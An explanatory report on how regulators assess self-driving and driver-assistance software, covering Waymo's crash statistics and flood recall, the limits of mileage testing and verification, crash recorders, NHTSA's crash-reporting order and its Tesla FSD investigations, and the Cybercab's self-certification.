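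A network can also change when engineers fit it to different hardware. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company has begun delivering FSD v14 lite to cars with older computers and cameras. It used distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate another. Waymo also distils large models into smaller ones that can run in a car. The copy may perform very well on average, but an inspector cannot assume that it matches the original in a rare scene such as the half-hidden child. If it does not, every car with the same version is likely to have the same fault. The International Transport Forum warns that crashes after an update could therefore come in clusters, while a statistical forecast might have assumed independent failures.

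### Do cars rewrite their own code while driving?

The Forum also makes the stronger claim that an automated vehicle's code may reconfigure itself using data from its own operation. On this view, the software "may substantially re-write itself later" and so invalidate its original approval. Some marketing encourages the same idea, such as an NVIDIA executive's promise of technology that would turn every car into a "living, learning machine".

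Tesla and Waymo describe a different process. According to Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025), the company uses data from its vehicles to train its networks, has a computing cluster for training in Texas, and improves the cars' functions through over-the-air software updates. At Waymo, automated tools pick out useful events from the fleet's driving, and engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation. The company releases the new version only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. On these accounts, the weights in a car stay the same between updates, so the car does not learn from its own driving during that time.

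Some features adapt to the individual car or owner. Tesla's navigation, for example, can set a destination based on the owner's habits, but that does not change how the car drives there. A manufacturer could in principle build a car that adjusts its driving network while it is being driven, but a regulator would have good reason to forbid it.

For the fleets described here, the correction helps regulators. They can approve a numbered version, keep a copy, and require evidence before the company releases the next one. The Forum is still right that an approval can go out of date, but this happens when a company issues an update, and regulators can ask for advance notice of updates.

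### Secrecy and randomness are separate problems

Some of what outsiders do not know about driving software is secret. Secrecy differs from technical opacity in that the company's own engineers could answer the question. Uber's engineers knew about the one-second pause before emergency braking because they had built it in, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could have learned about it too. But the engineers might have been unable to explain why the network switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and in that case a regulator could not have obtained an explanation by legal means either.

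NVIDIA publishes a family of open driving models called Alpamayo. Open models reduce secrecy because researchers can run their own experiments on them, but they are still large networks that nobody can read like a set of rules. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their review when the companies had released too little technical detail, so regulators can learn least from the literature about some of the systems on the road. Companies may also find it convenient to call something an unavoidable mystery when they could disclose more.

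A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for exactly the same input, although the International Transport Forum calls machine learning systems non-deterministic, meaning that they can respond differently to the same sensor inputs. Some planners do choose among possible paths partly at random, and tiny differences in timing or arithmetic can also change a result. Engineers can often remove these effects when they replay a recording.

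A deterministic system can still be hard to predict, because a car on the road never gets exactly the same input twice. Suppose a car slows down when its score for "pedestrian" exceeds 0.50. A child scores 0.51 in sunshine and 0.49 a minute later, when a cloud has dimmed the light. A person would see the same scene both times, but the car slows only the first time. Replaying a recording of the second input would reproduce the failure every time, which is useful to an investigator. But an inspector who wants to predict what will happen with the next child needs to test many different recordings.

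### Checks around the learned planner

Developers have tried to get around the problem by letting a learned planner propose a path and having separate software approve or reject it. The checker does not need to know why the planner chose the path. For the van, it could apply a simple rule that the car must be able to stop before any hidden space from which someone might step out:

stopping distance = (speed × reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

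Suppose the hidden space begins 12 metres ahead, the system needs half a second to react, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h the car needs about 14.4 metres to stop, so the checker rejects the plan. At 35 km/h it needs about 11.6 metres, so the checker approves the plan. An inspector can read this rule, test it and calculate its result for every speed.

The rule's guarantee holds only if its inputs are correct. If the system does not detect the hidden space, or the road is wetter than the software assumes, the car may hit the child even though the checker worked correctly. A strict rule can also make the car too slow to be useful. Along a row of parked vans, the next hidden space may always be only 3 metres ahead, and the formula then limits the car to about 14 km/h. To let the car go faster, engineers have to make an assumption about how likely children are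 to step out, which is the uncertain judgment the rule was supposed to avoid.

Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls it a "hard backstop", but it is based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so parts of it may be as hard to interpret as the planner. It also may not be fully independent of the planner. In Waymo's 2025 description, the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them, so a child the model fails to detect could be left out of both the planning and the validation.

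The layer also depends on correct information. A month after that description appeared, it evidently did not stop the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin, perhaps because the path would have been legal if the remote assistant's answer had been true.

NVIDIA's second system does its own perception, which should reduce shared errors. How much it helps depends on how often the two systems fail in the same scenes. Suppose each misses one half-hidden child in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both fail once in a million such scenes. If each system also misses half the children the other misses, both fail once in 2,000. Two systems that share sensors, or that learned from similar recordings, could be closer to the second figure. A regulator would need to test both systems on the same difficult scenes to measure how often they fail together.

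Runtime monitors check the system for signs of trouble while it drives, such as unfamiliar input, low confidence or sensors that disagree, and can then slow the car, stop it or call for help. They work well when errors come with a warning sign, but a network can be wrong with high confidence. Stopping also carries risks, as the stalled Waymos in San Francisco showed. Guan and colleagues list planning under uncertainty and runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

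### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks one case at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly in every case within stated limits. The original braking formula is easy to verify this way. Braking falls as the gap grows and rises with closing speed, so for all gaps up to 20 metres and all closing speeds of at least 8 metres per second, braking is weakest at 20 metres and 8 metres per second. The formula gives 60 percent braking at that point, which proves that the program never brakes less than that in this range.

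Neural networks are harder to verify because many of their units switch between two modes, depending on the input. Three hundred such units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of modes, and driving networks have far more units. Verification tools avoid checking each combination by calculating limits on the output for many combinations at once, but these limits tend to become too loose to be useful as networks grow. Researchers can prove properties of small networks, or show that tiny changes to one image will not alter a network's result. Neither Waymo's nor NVIDIA's description of its safeguards includes a proof that the company's learned planner is safe in traffic.

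Engineers can more realistically verify a simple checker, such as the stopping rule for the van. They could prove that the car will stop in time if the hidden space is where the software places it and the brakes perform as specified. Faster computers and better proof methods may extend such proofs to larger networks. Engineers would still need a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has written a definition, in terms of camera pixels, that covers every child who might be standing behind a van.

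## Can testing and road mileage reveal failures without looking inside?

An inspector who cannot interpret a driving network, or prove much about it, can still measure what the car does without knowing why. One way is to count a fleet's failures on the road. Another is to stage difficult situations on a test track or in a computer simulation.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a system fails at random, on average r times per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. A regulator looking at a clean record wants to rule out luck. She can claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below r once n is so large that a system failing at that rate would have only a 1 − C chance of getting that far:

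e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

To rule out a failure rate of one per million miles with 95 percent confidence, a fleet has to drive about three million miles without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied the formula to the American road death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

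Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the fleet's pace early that year, roughly four million miles a week, 275 million miles would take 16 months. But the cars drive these miles in ordinary service, so the public shares the risk while the company gathers evidence. Waymo also says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

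The same formula shows how long a particular defect can stay hidden. If a defect causes a failure once in 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. RAND's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars would take 16 months to drive that far, and Waymo's fleet would take less than eight weeks. A large fleet can therefore find rare failures quickly, but only after they happen in traffic.

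All this assumes that r stays the same. A software update can change it, and on a strict view the count of failure-free miles then restarts from zero. If a company drove four million miles a week and released new software every six weeks, each version would cover 24 million miles. Even if a version had no failures in those miles, that would show only that it fails less than once in 8 million miles. A regulator could give credit for older miles if there were good evidence that the update had not changed the rest of the driving, but Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard that is to establish.

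Waymo's safety data combine all its software releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes for each. Researchers studying automatic braking similarly group several manufacturers' systems. Combining data is reasonable for measuring a technology's average effect, but the result is a poor guide to the latest release.

### Tracks, catalogues and simulation

On a test track, engineers can repeat every ten minutes a scene that might occur once in 10 million miles of real traffic, such as a child stepping into the road. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe dummy pedestrians, cyclists and cars mounted on self-driving platforms so flat that the test car can run over them. Positioning equipment records where the test car is to within about a centimetre.

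The dummy has to resemble a child in every way that affects the software's detection, though, and nobody knows exactly which ways those are. It may be easier to detect than a real child in a dark coat, or it may move more smoothly. A car could then pass every run and still fail to detect a real child.

A scenario catalogue lists the situations to test and the ways each can vary, such as the car's speed, the light and the pedestrian's age. Ten such features with five possible values each give 9.8 million combinations, which would take 186 years to test on a single track at ten minutes per run.

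Simulation makes such numbers manageable. The driving software receives artificial sensor data, or a list of simulated objects, and its steering and braking change what happens next in the scene. Engineers can run thousands of scenes at once without endangering anyone. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the drivers' place. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

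This is encouraging evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human mistakes, but an archive of human crashes contains only human mistakes. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded its record of which way a pedestrian had been walking each time it reclassified her, an error no human driver makes. A simulator also includes only what its designers put into it. If they modelled a flooded road as ordinary tarmac with a shiny surface, the simulated car would cross it without trouble.

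Developers can also tune their software to the tests they expect. Euro NCAP announces its procedures in advance, so manufacturers can develop their cars with them in mind. This is partly the purpose of a published test, since a car that brakes better for the dummy will usually brake better for people too. With a trained network, the benefit may not carry over. Engineers could train it on thousands of pedestrians who cross at the test's three walking speeds, and its score would rise even if it remained poor at handling a child who stops halfway.

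Newer European rules therefore set requirements for a whole range of conditions and do not limit which cases an authority may test. The International Transport Forum also wants authorities to keep adding scenarios. If a fault appears in one out of 10,000 combinations of features, the mileage formula, with runs in place of miles, gives about 30,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95 percent chance of finding it. A simulator can easily do that many. But random selection only covers features that somebody put on the list, so if nobody included standing water, no number of runs will test for it.

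Some methods don't need a list. In shadow mode, the software runs without controlling the car while a human drives, and engineers look for moments when its plan differed from what the driver did. This can safely reveal surprises, but a rare event still has to happen in front of one of the cars, so the mileage formula applies again. Shadow mode also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had followed the software's plan.

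### What the crash records of driverless fleets show

The crash-rate comparisons below all concern Waymo, because other driverless companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Each comparison is with human drivers in the same areas and excludes motorways.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's own research, published in a peer-reviewed journal. The study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which was a preprint in July 2026, uses Waymo's mileage figures but is otherwise independent of the company. Waymo's data page is the most recent of the three sources. Its intervals below are approximate and were calculated from its crash counts.

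| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Fewer than human drivers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| | | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
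| | | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| | | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% | 77–85% |
| | | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

The main difficulty in comparing driverless cars with human drivers is that driverless-car companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention. IIHS researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Waymo instead adjusts the human injury figures upwards to account for crashes that people do not report. Both methods involve judgment, but they lead to similar results, so it is unlikely that either one created the driverless cars' advantage.

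Driverless cars' injury figures look better partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen about as much as crashes with an injury. That is a good answer to the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the benefit.

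Jang also included other companies. Their crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, but their mix of crash types can still be compared with that of human drivers. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes were counted. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

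A language model sorted the crash reports for this study, and its labels matched the official crash type only 74 percent of the time. Jang's checks suggest, though, that its errors made the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it was. The bigger limitation is that a company could crash ten times as often as Waymo and have the same mix of crash types. Waymo also accounted for 79 percent of the driverless crashes, and most of the rest came from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023. Neither study provides much evidence about newer competitors.

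The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong overall but much weaker for particular situations. IIHS found that they had 1.19 times as many crashes with cyclists per mile as human drivers, but that estimate is based on only three crashes and has an uncertainty interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set shows 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65, so the early IIHS figure was probably bad luck. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads, far too few to judge how well the cars cope with heavy rain.

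### One bad situation inside a good average

A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over all the situations it meets, weighted by how often it meets them:

overall rate = (share of miles in situation A × rate in A) + (share in B × rate in B) + …

If a situation is rare enough, cars can have a very high crash rate in it without much effect on their overall rate. For example, if Waymo's cars met a situation once in 10 million miles and injured someone every time, this would add about 27 injury crashes to the roughly 183 that happened over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's advantage over human drivers would fall from 82 percent to about 80 percent.

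Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded lanes involved a failure that the average did not reveal. On 20 April, one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. The recall covered all 3,791 of Waymo's cars capable of driving without a human. Waymo estimated that every one had the defect, meaning that on faster roads it "may slow but not stop" for water that might be too deep.

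By then, Waymo had driven about 200 million driverless miles with an excellent average safety record. The accident in San Antonio did not affect that average, because nobody was hurt and the city is not among the five areas that Waymo's data page covers.

The mileage formula would not have helped either, because it treats every mile as an equal and independent trial, while floods come in clusters. A fleet could drive 30 million dry miles without producing any evidence about floods, and then have dozens of cars facing deep water on the same afternoon. For this defect, the useful measure is the number of floods the cars have encountered.

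A staged test might well have caught the defect. Flooded roads are an obvious test scenario, and a tester would not have needed to know anything about the network. But the defect concerned faster roads, so a car that still had it could have passed a test by stopping for a flood on a quiet street. The recall report gives no cause, so we don't know whether the car had learned to carry on slowly or was following a rule someone had written.

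On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. A month later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on those alerts. A videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute because her Waymo got stuck three times (AJC, 2026).

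Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and the company was still developing a final remedy. A regulator could have anticipated the Atlanta failure without access to the software by asking what the cars would do if flooding began before the warning arrived.

### Human drivers are opaque too

Learners get a driving licence by passing a test, without anyone examining how their brains work. Doctors use general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work, because trials and long experience show what they do. By the same reasoning, a regulator who can measure how often driverless cars hurt people doesn't need to know what goes on inside the network.

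The road evidence on automated cars is in some ways better than it could be for a human driver. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 22,000 years to match Waymo's mileage. Crash counts are also harder to dispute than an explanation, which can sound convincing and be wrong. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that the public expects automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

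This argument is largely right about overall safety. If the figures for Waymo hold up, keeping its cars off the road until somebody can explain the network would probably lead to more deaths. But Teoh and colleagues note that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so beating it does not make a car safe. The International Transport Forum adds that an average can improve while the risk shifts from one group to another, and wants regulators to check for this.

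Outcome statistics are much weaker as a way of anticipating failures. They become available only after the cars are on the road, mostly cover older software, and reveal little about any one rare situation. Human drivers are opaque too, but regulators know a great deal about how they fail, and can predict that they will crash more when they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

Defenders of the argument reply, with good reason, that researchers got this knowledge from crash records and experiments, not from looking inside anyone's brain, and that they could study driving networks the same way. A tester could change one feature of a scene at a time, such as the depth of the water or the speed limit, and build a model of what the software responds to. Psychologists learned a lot about the limits of human memory this way. Such experiments would probably have found the flood defect, and regulators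 should ask for more of them.

Findings about human drivers stay useful for decades because the human brain changes little in that time, but a driving network can change every few weeks, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. People also differ from one another, so one driver's unusual blind spot usually endangers only the traffic around one car, whereas 3,791 Waymos shared the same blind spot.

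Even a little information from inside the system can narrow the search for the cause of a failure. In outcome statistics, the San Antonio accident would have appeared as one lost car. Waymo could report that the software had detected the water and driven on, so its engineers knew to examine the decision to continue before looking for a fault in the sensors.

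## What do crash reports and vehicle data tell regulators?

Waymo's engineers could find out what their software had done in the flood because the company runs its own cars and collects their data. Cars with partial automation usually belong to their drivers, so the manufacturer may not know about a crash, and the evidence about the software may be in a wrecked car in a police yard.

### What the cars recorded

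Nearly every new American car has an event data recorder, a device in the airbag control unit that saves a few seconds of data when it senses an impact. Federal rules specify what the recorder has to save, such as speed and braking. A rule published in December 2024 lengthens the record from the last 5 seconds before a crash to the last 20, but still doesn't require any data about automation. Investigators can get other data only if the manufacturer chose to record it.

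Ford had chosen to record a fair amount of data. The NTSB found that Ford's devices and data programmes captured the following in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024.

| Source | What it covers | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag control unit | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belt | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of gaze, one picture of the driver | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
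| Main BlueCruise module | What the sensors detected, warnings, pictures of the road | Nothing | Last 2 seconds |
| Driving data sent to Ford | Speed and BlueCruise status, every second | Stops 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from this trip |
| Gaze data sent to Ford | Alerts and changes in gaze | Stops 6 seconds before | Stops 23 seconds before |

The main BlueCruise module was the best source of evidence about the software, but it saved nothing from the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the module's power before it could save any data. However, police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never established why the data was missing. In Philadelphia the module worked as designed, but it saved only one 120-by-160-pixel image of the road per second. No device in either car recorded whether Ford's speed-limit function was on.

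Police downloaded the data from the airbag units on their own. The NTSB needed Ford's help to get data from the other modules, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. The NTSB concluded that without that help, neither its own investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

The European Union has stricter requirements for crash recorders, which have applied to new car models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The recorders must save the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule does not name partial automation, but it covers adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so a European investigator should be able to tell whether both were on. The NTSB has asked for similar American requirements since 2017. In autumn 2024, NHTSA's agenda included a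 first step towards adding automation data to its recorder rule, but the agency dropped the plan in 2025.

### How Ford found out

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when employees who monitor an online forum for Mach-E owners saw a post by the driver. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. A state police officer had asked the NTSB whether it had any experience with BlueCruise.

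In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call feature started dialling about two seconds after the impact and got through about seven minutes later, possibly to a call centre in neighbouring New Jersey. Ford's data on the call included the airbag deployment but not the status of BlueCruise. A separate Ford programme had logged BlueCruise in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the crash. Ford seems to have had both facts that made the crash reportable, but in two programmes that it had not designed to identify reportable crashes. In San Antonio, the emergency-call feature, which is off unless the owner enables it, made no call.

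### What companies have to report

NHTSA has required crash reports under a Standing General Order since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| Deadline | Partial automation (Level 2) | Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) |
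|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, and any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | No further crashes | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and cheaper ones if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |

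A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The five days to report start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which the order defines broadly enough to include a news story or an unverified customer complaint. But a company doesn't have to report crashes it hasn't heard about, and the order does not require cars to transmit crash data, so a manufacturer can comply fully and still miss most of its crashes. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically.

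Changes to the order's terms also affect comparisons over time. Until June 2025, companies had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, even if no airbag deployed and nobody went to hospital, so a drop in reports after that date would not necessarily mean that the roads had become safer.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the order covers 106 companies. The agency rejected several requests to widen it, and companies will not have to report near misses or how many miles their vehicles drive. NHTSA reasons that the order is an early-warning tool, not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

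That is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but it means NHTSA's public data include crashes but not crash rates. Anyone who wants a rate has to rely on the companies' own calculations. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) has called the gaps in NHTSA's data collection dangerous.

### Why Tesla files most of the reports

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85 percent of the total. The NTSB found that the next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, Ford filed 35, eight others filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine filed fewer than 10 each.

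Telematics, the wireless transmission of data from car to manufacturer, was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's crash reports. It is listed as the source for only two of Ford's crashes in the database. One of those happened during Ford's own testing, and according to the description of the other, the driver reported it.

Without telematics, Tesla would still have learned of at least the other 17 percent of its crashes, or about 415. That is four times the next manufacturer's total, so better detection probably does not explain the whole difference. If Ford learned of the same share of its crashes as Tesla would have without telematics, its 35 reports would represent at most about 200 crashes. Ford's reports would then be a large undercount, but even 200 crashes would be far below Tesla's total.

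The rest of the gap could come from how many cars each company has on the road, how much their owners use the automation, or how well the automation works. The reports do not include mileage, so regulators cannot use them to separate these explanations. Partial automation is common outside Tesla. Among 2023 models from manufacturers that account for 80 percent of the American fleet, not including Tesla, 54 percent of cars had lane-centring and adaptive cruise control.

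NHTSA gives the same warning in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes because it learns of more of them, and an owner who reports a crash may not mention that the automation was on. Ranking manufacturers by their reports would therefore penalize those with better telemetry. But Tesla's count may also be too low, since Electrek lists a separate NHTSA investigation into gaps in the company's crash reporting.

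The reports are much more useful for finding patterns within one company's fleet. Several crashes in the same unusual conditions justify a closer look, even if nobody knows how many other crashes went unreported.

### Two investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA usually begins an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, in which it gathers complaints, crash reports and the manufacturer's answers to decide whether a defect may exist. If the evidence is strong enough, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the engineering analysis as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. The manufacturer can also recall its vehicles voluntarily at any point, as Waymo did over school buses.

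NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then the inquiry covered 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal according to NHTSA. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports the agency's findings that FSD had not detected the poor visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

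NHTSA could reach these findings from the record of what the system detected and when it sounded an alert, without knowing how the network works. According to Strong, in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*, the agency will next assess whether the system can "detect degradation and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond". Almost no driver could respond in time to an alert that sounds just before impact.

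The second investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million cars on 7 October 2025, under the title *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025), the agency knew of 58 incidents, including cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's letter to Tesla that December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), lists what the agency wants to assess, including how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

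The count later rose to at least 80 violations, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. Owners complained about 62, Tesla reported 14, and the media reported four. The Standing General Order could not have produced most of this evidence, because running a red light without hitting anything is not a reportable crash. NHTSA learned of these failures early mainly through drivers' complaints.

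Neither investigation seems to have led to a recall so far. In July 2026 the Associated Press still described the visibility inquiry as an engineering analysis that could lead to one. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the inquiry into traffic violations, which UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned in October 2026 without reporting an outcome.

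### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can read NHTSA's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the visibility investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in their crash reports: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still receives all three, but they are the items an independent researcher would most need to work out whether the software was at fault and whether a later version did better.

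Software versions also complicate NHTSA's own work. Both Fords were running their factory software, so what investigators learned about BlueCruise from one crash applied to the other. But Tesla changes FSD while NHTSA is studying it. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the nine poor-visibility crashes, according to the Associated Press (2026). NHTSA has found failures both before and after updates.

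It can take a long time to tell from crash records whether a software update has worked. Suppose an old version of Tesla's software led to nine known crashes in 18 months, or one every two months on average. If a new version were no better, the chance of two months without a crash would be e^(−1), or about 37 percent. The chance of six months without one would be 5 percent, but by then Tesla may have released another version. NHTSA could get an answer sooner by having Tesla run the new software on sensor recordings from the nine crashes. This would work better for checking whether the software now detects fog than whether the driver would have reacted in time.

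### A driver's account and the pedal data

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house. The car killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that FSD was on.

The NTSB reported in July that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) notes that this finding contradicts the impression left by the driver's account. The two statements could both be true, since he may have switched FSD on and then overridden it. Without the pedal finding, the crash would have looked like a clear software failure.

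The finding is strong evidence that the car accelerated because the driver pressed the pedal, but it does not explain why he pressed it. He may have meant to brake, and a pedal sensor cannot record intent. NHTSA is also investigating the crash. The crash could still be reportable under the Standing General Order if FSD was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, so the number of FSD crash reports does not equal the number of FSD errors.

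Vehicle data also contradicted drivers' accounts in the BlueCruise cases. The Philadelphia driver told police that she had been going no faster than 64 mph, but the airbag unit recorded 72 mph. The San Antonio driver remembered no alerts, but Ford's transmitted data included two in the last half-minute before the crash.

### Can the driver's fault hide the software's?

Almost every Level 2 crash that begins with a software error also involves a driver who failed to catch it, so an investigator who wants to look no further can nearly always cite a true fact about the driver. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using her phone. Many people would think this explained the crash, even though the car also drove into a stationary vehicle without braking.

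Ford's devices saved more data about where the drivers were looking than about what the software had detected, which adds to the imbalance between evidence about drivers and evidence about software. Police can also test a driver for alcohol at the roadside or in hospital, but they have no comparable test for the software.

Most crashes are not investigated as thoroughly as these two. The Associated Press counted 46 special NHTSA investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance over the past decade. Even if all 46 investigations had taken place since 2021, there would be fewer than one for every 50 reports that Tesla filed.

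The federal agencies' work is nevertheless good evidence that blaming the driver need not end the inquiry. In both BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, but it also issued six new recommendations. Three went to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the Department of Transportation. All six concern design, data or guidelines for manufacturers rather than more careful driving. NHTSA's two FSD investigations likewise concern what the software detects and does, and the Autopilot recall changed the car's software because drivers were predictably inattentive. NHTSA says it uses the crash reports partly to judge whether manufacturers design adequately for foreseeable misuse.

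The Katy crash shows the opposite danger. It was reasonable to suspect the software, given FSD's record, but investigators acting on that suspicion would have looked for a defect that probably had nothing to do with the crash. They needed data on the driver's actions to rule out a defect as the cause.

The risk that the software's part goes unexamined seems greater in the thousands of crashes that federal investigators never study in depth than in those they do. Better recorders would help if they save the right data. The NTSB's proposed minimum for American cars includes whether the automation was available and switched on, which alerts it gave and whether it had a fault, but does not explicitly include what the sensors detected. In the Philadelphia crash, a recorder that met only this minimum could have shown that BlueCruise was on and had no fault, but not how late the system registered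 the stopped car.

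## What must companies show before these vehicles go on the road?

Even a perfect recorder provides evidence only after a crash. What a company must show beforehand depends on where it wants to run its cars. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, while in the European Union, Britain and China, an authority must approve them first.

### The Cybercab and American self-certification

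On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The Cybercab has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how much Tesla relied on its decision that certain standards do not apply.

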